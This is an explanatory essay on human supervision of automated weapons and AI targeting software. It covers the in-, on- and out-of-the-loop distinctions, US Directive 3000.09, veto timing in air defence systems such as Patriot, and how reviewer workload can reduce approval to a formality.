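# Human-on-the-loop supervision of weapons and how it becomes nominal approval

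## What in, on and out of the loop mean

The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to strike it and striking it, which starts again with each new target. With a human in the loop, the weapon system needs a person's approval before it uses force. With a human on the loop, the system finds and attacks targets by itself unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets, and nobody can approve or stop an individual attack.

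Armed forces that use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets usually reassure the public that a human remains in the loop. But a human can be part of the procedure and still contribute little to the decision. A person with too many cases, too little time or too little information may end up approving whatever the machine proposes.

### The three terms

Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic wrote *Losing Humanity* (2012) to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The report sorts robotic weapons by the amount of human involvement. In-the-loop weapons can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". On-the-loop weapons can do so "under the oversight of a human operator who can override the robots' actions". Out-of-the-loop weapons can do so "without any human input or interaction".

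Human Rights Watch also counted on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous if their supervision was so limited that they were effectively out of the loop. So even in 2012, a weapon's classification depended on what its supervisor could do, not just on whether it had one.

Later usage has, if anything, become looser. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites the 2012 definition but says "in the loop" generally conveys a degree of direct human involvement. That description covers both an officer who spends a day on a target file and one who presses a button after software has found, identified and ranked the target.

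### The Pentagon's weapon classes

The United States sets its policy on such weapons in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which dates from 2012. The directive does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the directive's 2023 revision, noted that the phrase never appeared in the department's policy. Horowitz (2025), who had been the Pentagon official responsible for the revision, was still correcting the same mistake two years after it in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The department does require a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is vaguer than the meaningful human control that critics demand (enough information, time and authority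 for people to determine each use of force).

The directive's classes turn on who selects the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon, in the 2023 wording that DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
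- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can do the same, but its design allows an operator to override it.

These classes correspond only roughly to the loop terms. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* pairs "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones. That leaves "out of the loop" for autonomous weapons, but Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the Pentagon's autonomous class also includes the supervised weapons. When an American official calls a weapon autonomous, a person may still be watching it, ready to intervene.

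The pairing of "in the loop" with "semi-autonomous" is imperfect too, because an operator may select a whole group in advance. The directive's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, which raises the question of whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks in the area. A human chose the formation, but it is unclear whether that human also chose a tank that a drone later finds alone, and the directive does not settle it.

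The 2023 edition changed little in these definitions. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it dropped the word "human" before "operator", though an operator is still by definition a person. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered the Secretary of War (the defence secretary) to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the privacy group EPIC (2026), dates the order to 5 June, so the deadline fell on 3 September. An edition issued under that order may define the classes differently.

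### Five levels of control

Three terms are too few to describe what the human does. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and a prominent critic of autonomous weapons, proposed a five-level scale in his 2016 chapter *Staying in the Loop*. A simple way to tell the levels apart is to ask what happens if the human does nothing.

| Sharkey's level | If the human does nothing | Loop term |
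|---|---|---|
| 1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | No attack | In the loop |
| 2. Software offers a list of targets and a human chooses which to attack | No attack | In the loop |
| 3. Software selects one target and a human must approve it before the attack | No attack | In the loop |
| 4. Software selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto | The attack goes ahead | On the loop |
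| 5. Software selects a target and attacks without human involvement | The attack goes ahead; nobody was asked | Out of the loop |

The middle column changes once, between levels 3 and 4. If the person is asleep, distracted or cut off by a broken radio link, the attack cannot happen at levels 1 to 3, but it can go ahead from level 4 onward. This difference is why militaries and lawyers attach weight to the words "in the loop".

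Levels 1 to 3 all count as "in the loop", but they require very different amounts of work from the human. At level 1, Sharkey wanted a commander who understands the situation around the target at the time of the attack, has time to consider whether the attack is necessary and appropriate, and can call it off. At level 3, a person receives one proposal and approves or rejects it. Sharkey thought this inadequate because people tend to accept a ready-made answer. An official can therefore say truthfully that a human approved every strike without revealing which level was in operation.

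### Weapons, decision support, and the path of a target

Much of the AI now in military use is not part of a weapon. A weapon system delivers force, while a decision support system is software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets for the people who decide. It does not release weapons itself. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. A program that gives an officer a list of coordinates does not obviously belong to either class, although the list may largely determine what the weapon later hits. Just Security notes that AI already automates or advises on steps before and after weapons are fired in the war in Iran, and that it is unclear where the directive would place AI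 agents that propose whole courses of action to commanders.

This invented example follows one target from beginning to end. The sequence is simplified; armies divide the work differently, and they merge steps when a target is about to move.

1. A surveillance drone films a lorry under some trees. Software compares the images with others and marks the lorry as a probable rocket launcher.
2. An analyst looks at the marked images, perhaps alongside radio intercepts, and either discards the detection or turns it into a target nomination, which is a proposal to attack a particular person, object or place. In a more automated arrangement the software drafts the nomination itself.
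3. The nomination goes to a targeting cell, the staff who check nominations. They examine whether the lorry is what the file calls it, whether a protected site stands nearby, how many civilians the blast could reach, and which weapon would suit. A legal adviser may comment.
4. A commander with the necessary authority approves the nomination, rejects it or asks for more information.
5. A crew with a weapon in range receives the order, confirms the position and fires. The weapon guides itself, or follows the coordinates, to the lorry.

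The strike on the lorry goes ahead only if the analyst, the targeting cell, the commander and the crew all act. By the test in the table, a decision support system therefore always has a human in the loop, simply because it cannot fire a weapon itself.

Four people may approve a strike without each making an independent judgment, though. The cell may work from the analyst's description, the commander may read the cell's summary, and the crew may receive little more than a position and a target type. If nobody after the first step looks at the images again, all four have relied on a single identification made by the software. An outsider can count the signatures to learn how many people could have refused the strike, but would have to know what each of them saw to learn how many had grounds to refuse.

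### Where the loop is drawn

The label also depends on which part of the process it describes. With a modern radar-guided air-to-air missile, the pilot picks out an aircraft on the radar, decides that it is hostile and fires. The missile flies towards the expected meeting point, often with updates from the pilot's aircraft, then switches on its own radar and homes in. A human is in the loop if the loop means the decision to launch, but not if it means the last seconds of flight, when the missile will follow whatever its radar has locked on to.

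American policy classes such fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous if the operator has selected the target and the firing procedures make it likely that the seeker will find only that target. This seems reasonable for a short flight towards an aircraft the pilot has just identified. It seems less reasonable as the flight gets longer and the search area wider, because the decision at launch then determines less about what the weapon will hit. The example of the scattered tanks shows the same problem, with a gap of 20 minutes.

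A change in operating procedure can move a weapon from one class to another, even if the hardware stays the same. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", and according to Just Security the drone can carry out an entire mission alone. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on whether to engage. As reportedly used, the Altius therefore has a human in the loop, and a new procedure could put that person back on the loop.

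Outsiders may find it hard to establish which mode a force has used. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that engaged retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's strike missions. Examining the drone would show what it can do, but not which mode it operated in during the events in Libya.

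A sentry gun with an off switch is a borderline case, because the switch alone does not determine whether the human is on the loop. Suppose a gun on a perimeter fence detects movement and fires by itself, while a guard in a control room can switch it off. If the guard sees each detection and has time to use the switch before the gun fires, the guard is on the loop. If the guard learns of an engagement only from the sound of the shot, the switch can only prevent later shootings, and the human is out of the loop for the person at the fence. The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense's directive allowed supervised weapons for the local defence of crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, but excluded human beings as targets.

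### Nominal approval

All of these cases concern the point at which a person may intervene, but a person can be at the right point and still change nothing. Major Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer whom Human Rights Watch quotes in *Losing Humanity*, wrote in 2012 that oversight would not be effective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp to approve an engagement". Thurnher favoured lethal autonomous robots, so this concern is not limited to their opponents.

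An approval is nominal when it is on record but could not realistically have come out differently, whatever the merits of the case. Suppose a reviewer in a targeting cell receives each nomination as one line of text giving a position, the words "rocket launcher" and a confidence score. The images are on a separate system that takes five minutes to open, and a new line arrives every minute. One line refers to a real launcher and another to a farmer's water tanker that the software has misidentified. The two lines look alike, and the reviewer approves both.

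Both approvals are nominal, even the correct one, because the reviewer would also have approved the strike if the launcher had been a tanker. Good results therefore do not prove control, since a reviewer who never looks will usually be right if the software is usually right. A fast approval does not prove a lack of control either. An officer who has just watched the lorry fire a salvo can use real judgment and still approve the strike in a second.

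The system in this example formally has a human in the loop, at level 3 of Sharkey's scale, because it waits for a yes. Once the reviewer says yes by routine and intervenes only when something looks wrong, the strike in practice goes ahead unless a person objects, as it would with a human on the loop. If nothing on the screen could look wrong in the minute available, the reviewer has no real ability to stop the strike, and the human is effectively out of the loop. Human Rights Watch applied this reasoning in 2012 to weapons with weak human supervision. Applying it to weapons and software that wait for permission raises the question of when a system labelled "in the loop" works in practice like one that is on or out of it, and the value of human approval depends on the answer.

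## How supervision by veto works and when the veto fails

Most military experience with human-on-the-loop weapons comes from air and missile defence. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with anti-ship missiles, which convinced navies that their existing defences reacted too slowly. One result was the American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service around 1980 and can find, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, put the number built by 2017 at over 850, for more than 20 states.

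Air defence systems generally have two modes. In manual mode, an operator authorises each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires within limits people set beforehand, while an operator watches and can stop it. A force whose system has an automatic mode doesn't have to use it. Lord Astor, answering for the British Ministry of Defence in 2014, said that a human had to authorise weapons release even with Phalanx.

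### One engagement, step by step

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, deals with a target. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army's research laboratory, first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s. A typical battery has a radar, several launchers and an engagement control station, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. Only the two or three people in the control station have direct control over an engagement.

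In automatic mode, by the accounts of Hawley and of Bode and Watts, an engagement runs roughly like this:

1. The radar detects an object and follows it, while software calculates its course and speed. The operator sees a symbol on a screen and can ask headquarters or other batteries about it.
2. The software classifies the object as an aircraft, a ballistic missile, a cruise missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars). It relies on features such as the flight profile and the point of origin. The system can also send a radio query that friendly aircraft should answer. The operator sees the resulting category, and can query the system about it or compare it with outside information.
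3. If there are several targets, the software ranks them. The operator has to judge whether the object is hostile and whether the rules of engagement allow an attack.
4. The system fires unless the operator halts the engagement. In the Patriot's other mode, which Hawley calls semi-automatic, it will not fire until the operator authorises it.
5. The missile flies towards the target. The operator can still abort it in flight.

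The veto window opens when the operator can first tell that an engagement is coming and closes when an abort order would be too late to have any effect. Its length depends on how fast the target approaches, how soon the system fires and how long the missile takes to arrive. The operator's screen may not show a countdown.

Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode is that operators can halt an engagement but have few ways to influence how the system arrives at one.

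A Patriot system in automatic mode can fire without further operator action only if its launchers are set to ready. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders wanted a second look before the system fired, so units left it in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, where they would not fire unless an operator acted. Once somebody ordered the launchers to ready, the first available one would fire at whatever the system was set to engage unless an operator intervened. An officer who gave that order meaning only to prepare set off the launch that destroyed a US Navy F-18. By contrast, the crew of USS Vincennes decided to fire when they shot at an Iranian airliner in 1988.

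### The time a veto needs

A veto works only if the supervisor can complete three tasks before the window closes:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act ≤ veto window

Suppose the supervisor has 20 seconds to veto an engagement. The supervisor takes 5 seconds to notice the new engagement among the other symbols, 12 to find that the target matches the flight plan of a friendly aircraft, and 4 to give the abort order. The order comes after 21 seconds, one second too late, although the supervisor was alert and reached the right conclusion.

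Real veto windows can be much shorter. Bode and Watts give a reported response time of around six seconds, from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode, for five close-in defence systems (the Crotale, Kashtan-M, Goalkeeper, Rapier FSC and Pantsir-S1). A supervisor therefore has less than six seconds to prevent the first shot. The Russian S-400, which has a longer range, takes an estimated nine to ten seconds. The British Ministry of Defence found that one Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute to decide whether to engage.

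Designers can shorten the time a supervisor needs. According to Defence Blog's *Raytheon engineers integrates gamer-style interface into Patriot system*, Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, has developed a display with 3-D visuals and easy-to-read status pages, and found faster reactions in its own tests. An independent test would be more convincing, but the aim is sensible, because reading the screen two seconds faster would give the supervisor in the example above enough time to veto.

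How quickly a crew notices something also depends on what happened earlier in the shift. Major General Michael Vane, then in command at the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers people very poor at this kind of supervision, which requires them to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens and to have a good picture of the surrounding airspace when something does.

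### How often the veto succeeds

Even when the window is long enough for some vetoes, a supervisor will miss others. Take an invented system that sometimes starts to engage a friendly aircraft by mistake:

- In 80% of these cases, the supervisor looks at the engagement before it is too late.
- When the supervisor looks, the chance of recognising the mistake is 60%.
- When the supervisor recognises it, the chance of stopping the engagement in time is 50%.

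The chance that all three happen is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24, so the supervisor stops about one error in four. None of the three probabilities is very low by itself, but the error goes through if any one of the three doesn't happen, so recognising an error too late has the same result as never looking.

The calculation also helps in choosing which repairs to make. An alarm that made the supervisor look every time would raise the success rate only from 24% to 30%. A longer window that let the supervisor act on every recognised error would double it to 48%. In practice the steps share the same few seconds, so a supervisor who checks more carefully will recognise more errors but have less time to stop them.

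A second supervisor with the same success rate would raise the total to about 42% if the two failed independently. Two people in the same control station probably wouldn't, because if the software labels a friendly jet as a missile, both of them see the same wrong label.

### What happens when the supervisor does nothing

The same invented supervisor would do better if the system had to wait for approval. The table shows what happens to 100 mistaken engagements under each rule, assuming that the supervisor pays equal attention in both cases and never approves an engagement without looking at it.

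| What the supervisor does | Cases | If silence means fire | If firing needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look in time | 20 | Fires | Waits |
| Looks but misses the mistake | 32 | Fires | Fires, with approval |
| Recognises the mistake too late for a veto | 24 | Fires | Supervisor refuses |
| Recognises the mistake in time for a veto | 24 | Supervisor stops it | Supervisor refuses |
| Total mistaken attacks | | 76 | 32 |

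Requiring approval prevents the attacks that result from inattention or slowness, but not the 32 in which the supervisor looks and sees nothing wrong. The advantage also shrinks if the supervisor approves by habit. If the supervisor habitually approved the 20 cases that nobody looked at, mistaken attacks would rise from 32 to 52.

Requiring approval delays correct engagements as well as mistaken ones when the supervisor isn't looking. If the 100 cases were real incoming missiles, the defence would not fire in 20 of them until someone paid attention.

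In 2003, the US Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley noted that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to obtain that approval, and thought the rule had in effect removed the Patriot from combat. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

Whether a weapon should fire by default when its supervisor doesn't respond depends on the harm a delay would cause. A ship's crew under missile attack may die if the defence waits ten seconds for approval. An attack on a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow can usually wait until someone has looked at the file, and it is hard to see why silence should ever count as permission in such a case.

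### Experiments on consent and exception

Automation researchers call the two arrangements management by consent, in which the machine proposes an action and waits, and management by exception, in which it acts unless a person objects. The table above is based on the assumption that people pay the same attention under both. Experiments can test this, but the evidence is limited for such an important question.

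Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, an instruction contained incompatible goals, and in others, the aircraft's automation carried out an instruction incorrectly. The pilots had the authority to refuse what the automation proposed, but they often failed to detect the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the action go ahead.

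The pilots were particularly bad at catching faults in how the automation carried out an instruction. They were most likely to miss these faults when the automation did more than they had expected. Olson and Sarter blamed the system's poor feedback and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next.

The experiment shows that the right to refuse is of little use to people who can't see what they should refuse. It cannot show whether management by exception would have been worse, because all the pilots worked by consent. For weapons, the corresponding row in the table is the one where the supervisor looks but misses the mistake, and changing the default does not prevent that. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready had a similar problem, because the system did more in response than the officer expected.

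The comparison with weapons is weak in other respects. The pilots were checking how an aircraft would follow a route, and nobody was trying to deceive them, whereas a weapon's supervisor has to judge what an object is and whether it is hostile. Every descent also contained a conflict for the pilots to find. If a weapon system makes one mistake in a thousand engagements, its supervisors will have learned to expect none and might well do worse than the pilots.

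Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared management by consent, management by exception and manual control in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (2002). Twelve participants used all three to supervise one, two or four simulated drones in a task that involved finding targets. The software's advice was always correct for some participants and correct 95% of the time for the others, and nobody knew beforehand which they would get. Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over both alternatives. The effects on workload, situation awareness and trust were less consistent and depended on the other conditions.

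This is some evidence against the assumption that a machine which doesn't wait for permission must get more done. But the experiment tested only twelve people, with at most four drones each. It is weak evidence about a gun that has six seconds to hit a missile, because a person who has to approve each shot may be too slow. It is more relevant to drones that search an area for targets, because their operators often have time to consider a proposal.

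### The claim that control is already minimal

Bode and Watts argue that human control in air defence has already been reduced so far that it is sometimes meaningless. They catalogued the automated functions of 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated, and then examined incidents in which four systems shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. In their view, decades of software upgrades have turned operators from active controllers into monitors with "minimal but impossibly complex roles".

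"Minimal" refers to how little operators do in a normal engagement, and "impossibly complex" to what they must do when something goes wrong. An operator who has sat through hours of correct classifications must spot the wrong one, understand why the software produced it and intervene within seconds. Bode and Watts say that to do this, operators must understand how the system selects targets, understand the situation outside and be able to question the system's output. The incidents they studied suggest that operators often lacked one or more of these abilities. Some didn't know about weaknesses in their system that the armed forces had known about for years.

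They also argue that armed forces have come to treat this limited role as normal without debating it in public. Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations tend to focus on future technology, while the daily use of existing systems is setting a standard for how little a human may do.

The evidence supports some parts of this argument better than others. Bode and Watts chose the incidents because supervision had failed in them, so the incidents show that it can fail badly but not how often it does. The catalogue relies on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing material, and its compilers describe the entries as more indicative than definite. A six-second response time is good evidence that nobody can deliberate about that engagement, but it does not show how often crews switch on the automatic mode.

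Bode and Watts also classify a system that needs approval for each target as human on the loop, not in the loop. They argue that when time is short, the required approval becomes a time-limited veto in practice. Their argument is fair for an operator who always approves, but an operator who does nothing still prevents the launch, because the system cannot fire without approval.

The outcome may depend on more than automation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's management of the Patriot with the US Navy's management of Aegis, its shipborne air defence system, and finds that the Army leaned towards trusting the machine and the Navy towards trusting the human. It concludes that organisations can use the same tools very differently, depending on doctrine and training, though accidents remain possible under either approach. Hawley likewise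 thought that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, but after 35 years he was no longer sure what adequate training for the job would look like.

### When a short veto may be acceptable

The usual reply is that a short time to veto is acceptable when the machine's task is narrow and people have set its limits in advance. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, took this position in 2020 on Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome. Bode and Watts quote it as saying that these systems work within tight parameters in fairly controlled environments, "target munitions rather than people" and allow a human to override them. The campaign concluded that they seemed to be under meaningful human control.

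On this view, most of the control comes before the engagement. A captain decides when to switch the gun on, which directions it covers and what kind of object it may fire at. If only missiles diving at the ship meet those criteria, a supervisor will rarely have anything to veto, and a wrong veto could sink the ship. A veto that stops only one error in four may then be tolerable, because the captain's earlier decisions have made errors rare.

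Hawley's history of the Patriot shows both the merit and the limits of this reply. An engineer told him that the Patriot's automatic mode derived from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thought near-autonomous operation was reasonable there, because little else flies at that height and the alternative was nuclear destruction. The Patriot works lower down, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft, and its software handled ambiguous cases poorly. The Army's original guidance was not to use the automatic mode at all. The Army began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because operators could not handle ballistic missile engagements manually.

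The limits on the target can't always be tight either. If engineers describe a hostile missile too precisely, the system will ignore one that flies a little slower or arrives from an unusual angle, but a looser description is more likely to fit a friendly aircraft. The range of targets for the same type of weapon can also expand. Phalanx can engage small boats, which have people in them, and Russia's state arms exporter advertises a similar gun, the AK-630M-2, for use against enemy troops and firing points on the shore.

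The reply is therefore convincing for a ship's gun that its captain switches on for a few minutes in empty waters, but much less so for a battery that stays in automatic mode for days under busy airspace. It also depends on the supervisor having only one engagement to watch. The S-400 can reportedly engage up to 36 targets at once, and its crew would have to divide the same few seconds among them.

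## How volume and staffing set the time for each decision

The speed and distance of an incoming missile limit how long the supervisor of an air defence battery has to decide. Reviewers in a targeting cell are usually limited by the number of targets nominated for review. A warehouse will still be there tomorrow, but hundreds of new nominations may have arrived by then, and time spent reviewing the warehouse leaves less for the others.

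### The time available per case

The average time for each nomination depends on three numbers:

time per case = reviewers on duty × working time ÷ nominations arriving

A hypothetical targeting cell with ten reviewers on duty at all times has 14,400 minutes of reviewing time per day. If 1,000 nominations arrive per day, each can get at most 14.4 minutes on average. If 5,000 arrive, the limit falls to about 2.9 minutes.

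Reviewers also have to eat, brief their replacements and wait for answers from other units during a shift. If reviews take up 70% of their time, the average time per nomination falls to about 10 minutes at 1,000 nominations a day and 2.0 minutes at 5,000.

Keeping ten reviewers on duty around the clock takes 1,680 hours of work a week, or 42 people working 40 hours each. An army that announces a cell of 42 reviewers may therefore have only ten at work when a nomination arrives. If two of them must check each case independently, each reviewer has half as much time per case.

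The same calculation applies to each stage of approval, and the stage with the fewest people has the least time per decision. A single commander who had to approve all 1,000 nominations would have less than a minute and a half for each, even working all 24 hours, and only 17 seconds for each if there were 5,000.

An average review time can hide sensible differences in how long reviewers spend on each case. At 5,000 nominations a day, reviewers could spend one minute on nine cases out of ten and still have about 11 minutes for each of the rest. But this works only if they can tell within a minute which cases are difficult. Reviewers would have treated the water tanker in the earlier example as an easy case, because its line of text looked like any other.

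The number of targets in a campaign is therefore not enough to work out the review time. This matters when assessing the disputed accounts of review in Gaza and the tempo of the US campaign against Iran.

### Why delays grow before the cell is full

Utilisation is the share of working time that people spend on their tasks. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once their utilisation passed 70%. Those studies dealt with the supervision of vehicles and missiles, so 70% is only a rule of thumb for people who read target files.

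Queueing theory gives a separate reason to leave some slack. In its simplest model, cases arrive at random, one reviewer handles them in order, and some take much longer than others. The average time from a case's arrival to its decision is then:

average time in the system = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

The service rate is the number of cases the reviewer can handle per hour. A reviewer who needs ten minutes per case on average has a service rate of 6.

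| Cases arriving per hour | Utilisation | Average time from arrival to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 70% | 33 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour |
| 5.7 | 95% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 6 or more | 100% or more | No stable average; the queue keeps growing |

Between the second and third rows, arrivals rise by 14%, but the delay more than triples because a reviewer can't save idle minutes for later. When several cases arrive together, the reviewer can clear the backlog only with spare capacity. At 5 arrivals an hour, the reviewer has room for one extra case per hour, so a backlog of three takes about three hours to clear. At 5.7 an hour, it takes about ten, and another cluster will probably arrive before then.

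A shared queue helps a great deal, because a long case holds up only one reviewer. If ten such reviewers share a queue, the corresponding formula gives an average time of about 27 minutes at 95% utilisation. The average rises steeply only at higher utilisation, reaching about an hour and three-quarters at 99%. Real cases may arrive less evenly than in the model. If software finishes with a night's drone footage and sends 200 nominations at once, the delays will be longer than these.

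A mobile launcher may have left after three hours, and a strike on its old position could hit whoever has moved in since. So a cell with a growing queue will feel pressure to shorten it.

### What an overloaded cell can do

Our ten reviewers have been spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 nominations a day. If they start to receive 5,000 a day, they have six basic options, which they can combine.

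| Response | What happens in this cell | What an outsider could later find |
|---|---|---|
| Let the queue grow | The backlog rises by about 4,000 cases a day | Old, undecided cases |
| Add staff | About 50 reviewers must be on duty instead of ten | Duty rosters |
| Discard nominations | Four in five get no review and no strike | Expired or rejected cases, unless the software drops them before anyone sees them |
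| Check only a sample | Reviewers examine one in five and pass the others unseen | A written sampling rule, if there is one, or files that nobody opened |
| Approve in batches | Each group of five gets ten minutes and one decision | Approvals that share a time stamp |
| Shorten each review | Each case gets two minutes | Short review times, if the system records them |

The options put different people at risk. Discarding a nomination means no strike, so a real launcher could survive and fire. Sampling, batches and shorter reviews allow strikes to continue, but endanger whoever is at the target if the software is wrong.

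Shortening the reviews is also the hardest response to detect. It leaves no backlog and leads to no request for more staff, and a named person still approves each case individually. The usual measures of performance even improve, so a commander who watches only the backlog will think the problem is solved. For example, if the single reviewer with 5.7 arrivals an hour cuts the average review from ten minutes to two, the average delay falls from 3 hours 20 minutes to about two and a half minutes.

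Shorter reviews may solve the problem if the reviewers had been wasting eight of their ten minutes, but the review time alone doesn't show whether they were. Reviewers who see the queue growing can speed up without an order, while most of the other responses need a decision from someone in charge.

### How many systems one person can supervise

The operator of several drones has a related problem, because each drone needs attention again and again. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed ways to measure how much attention robots demand. A robot's neglect time is how long a person can ignore it before it performs too badly. Its interaction time is how long the person then needs to put it right. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively, and Cummings and Mitchell give the formula as:

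fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a drone can manage alone for 8 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 8 ÷ 2 + 1 = 5 drones, the most one operator can handle. The operator spends 2 minutes on each drone in turn and returns to the first just as it needs help, so he or she is busy 100% of the time. Each drone takes up 20% of the operator's time, so limiting the workload to 70% would allow only three drones.

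Cummings and Mitchell objected that the formula leaves out waiting time. A drone in trouble may have to wait until the operator finishes with another one or notices the problem. They added these waits to the interaction time. If each drone in the example waits 2 minutes, the fan-out drops to 8 ÷ 4 + 1 = 3.

The researchers then measured the waits in a simulation. Twelve people each supervised four drones attacking air defences, in one session with 7 events that required a change of plan and another with 13. Three people used each of the four versions of the software. The most automated version armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

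Drones waited an average of 264 seconds when operators didn't notice that they needed attention, compared with 35 seconds when they were waiting in the queue. Including all the waits cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. Even the version with the veto, which did much of the work itself, lost 36%.

These percentages are rough because each version had only three people, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time. A list of waiting nominations on a screen is hard to overlook, so a targeting cell may lose less time noticing what needs attention than a supervisor who has to spot which of several weapons is about to do something wrong.

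The best-known experiment on supervising many weapons at once used the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and reassign them to urgent targets. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three objective performance measures and had less situational awareness. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues (2007) therefore estimated that one operator could control up to 12.

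*The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes the operators' two screens. One showed the missiles and targets on a map, with a time bar for launches, impacts and fuel. The other had a table for comparing the missiles available for a new target, and a chat window where a simulated superior asked questions such as how many targets had been destroyed.

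The instructors repeatedly told participants that redirecting missiles came first and chat last. Many still answered all their messages before turning to an urgent target. Those who kept answering for ten seconds or more after an alert tended to have lower overall scores. Cummings had not planned this analysis and calls it exploratory, but it suggests that an overloaded cell may not follow its priority list. The time-per-case formula assumes that reviewers spend their time on reviews, but some of that time will go to messages and other interruptions on the screen.

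The figure of twelve missiles does not carry over to other weapons. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared similar studies and found estimates of about five per operator for combat drones on a mission against air defences, and eight for a type of search munition, assuming automation that did not yet exist. They thought the numbers were hard to compare because the studies defined "control" differently. The Tomahawk operators did not fly the missiles and made few decisions about each one. They also received their targets from others, so the experiment measured how many missiles a person can allocate rather than how many targets a person can check.

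### The US Air Force's recent trials

Newer trials have used software that drafts much of the decision. In 2025 the US Air Force began DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of sprints that last about two weeks each. Companies build tools for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets, and crews work with and without the tools for comparison.

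The second, DASH 2, was about choosing a weapon for a target someone had already identified. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

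A person who spent one minute on each of those 6,000 solutions would need 100 hours. In practice nobody would read them all, because a commander needs only a few options per problem. If software also chooses those few, it discards most of the options before a person sees them.

Some of the solutions were also wrong. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying that a human would have to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future to make sure the plans were viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude partly blamed the errors on the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks. The Department of War describes a case in which one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. Without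 that change, a reviewer would have had to catch three bad recommendations in every ten.

DASH 3 moved on to full attack plans, including routes, fuel and supporting aircraft. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an account from the US military's media service, says that the tools took less than a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable.

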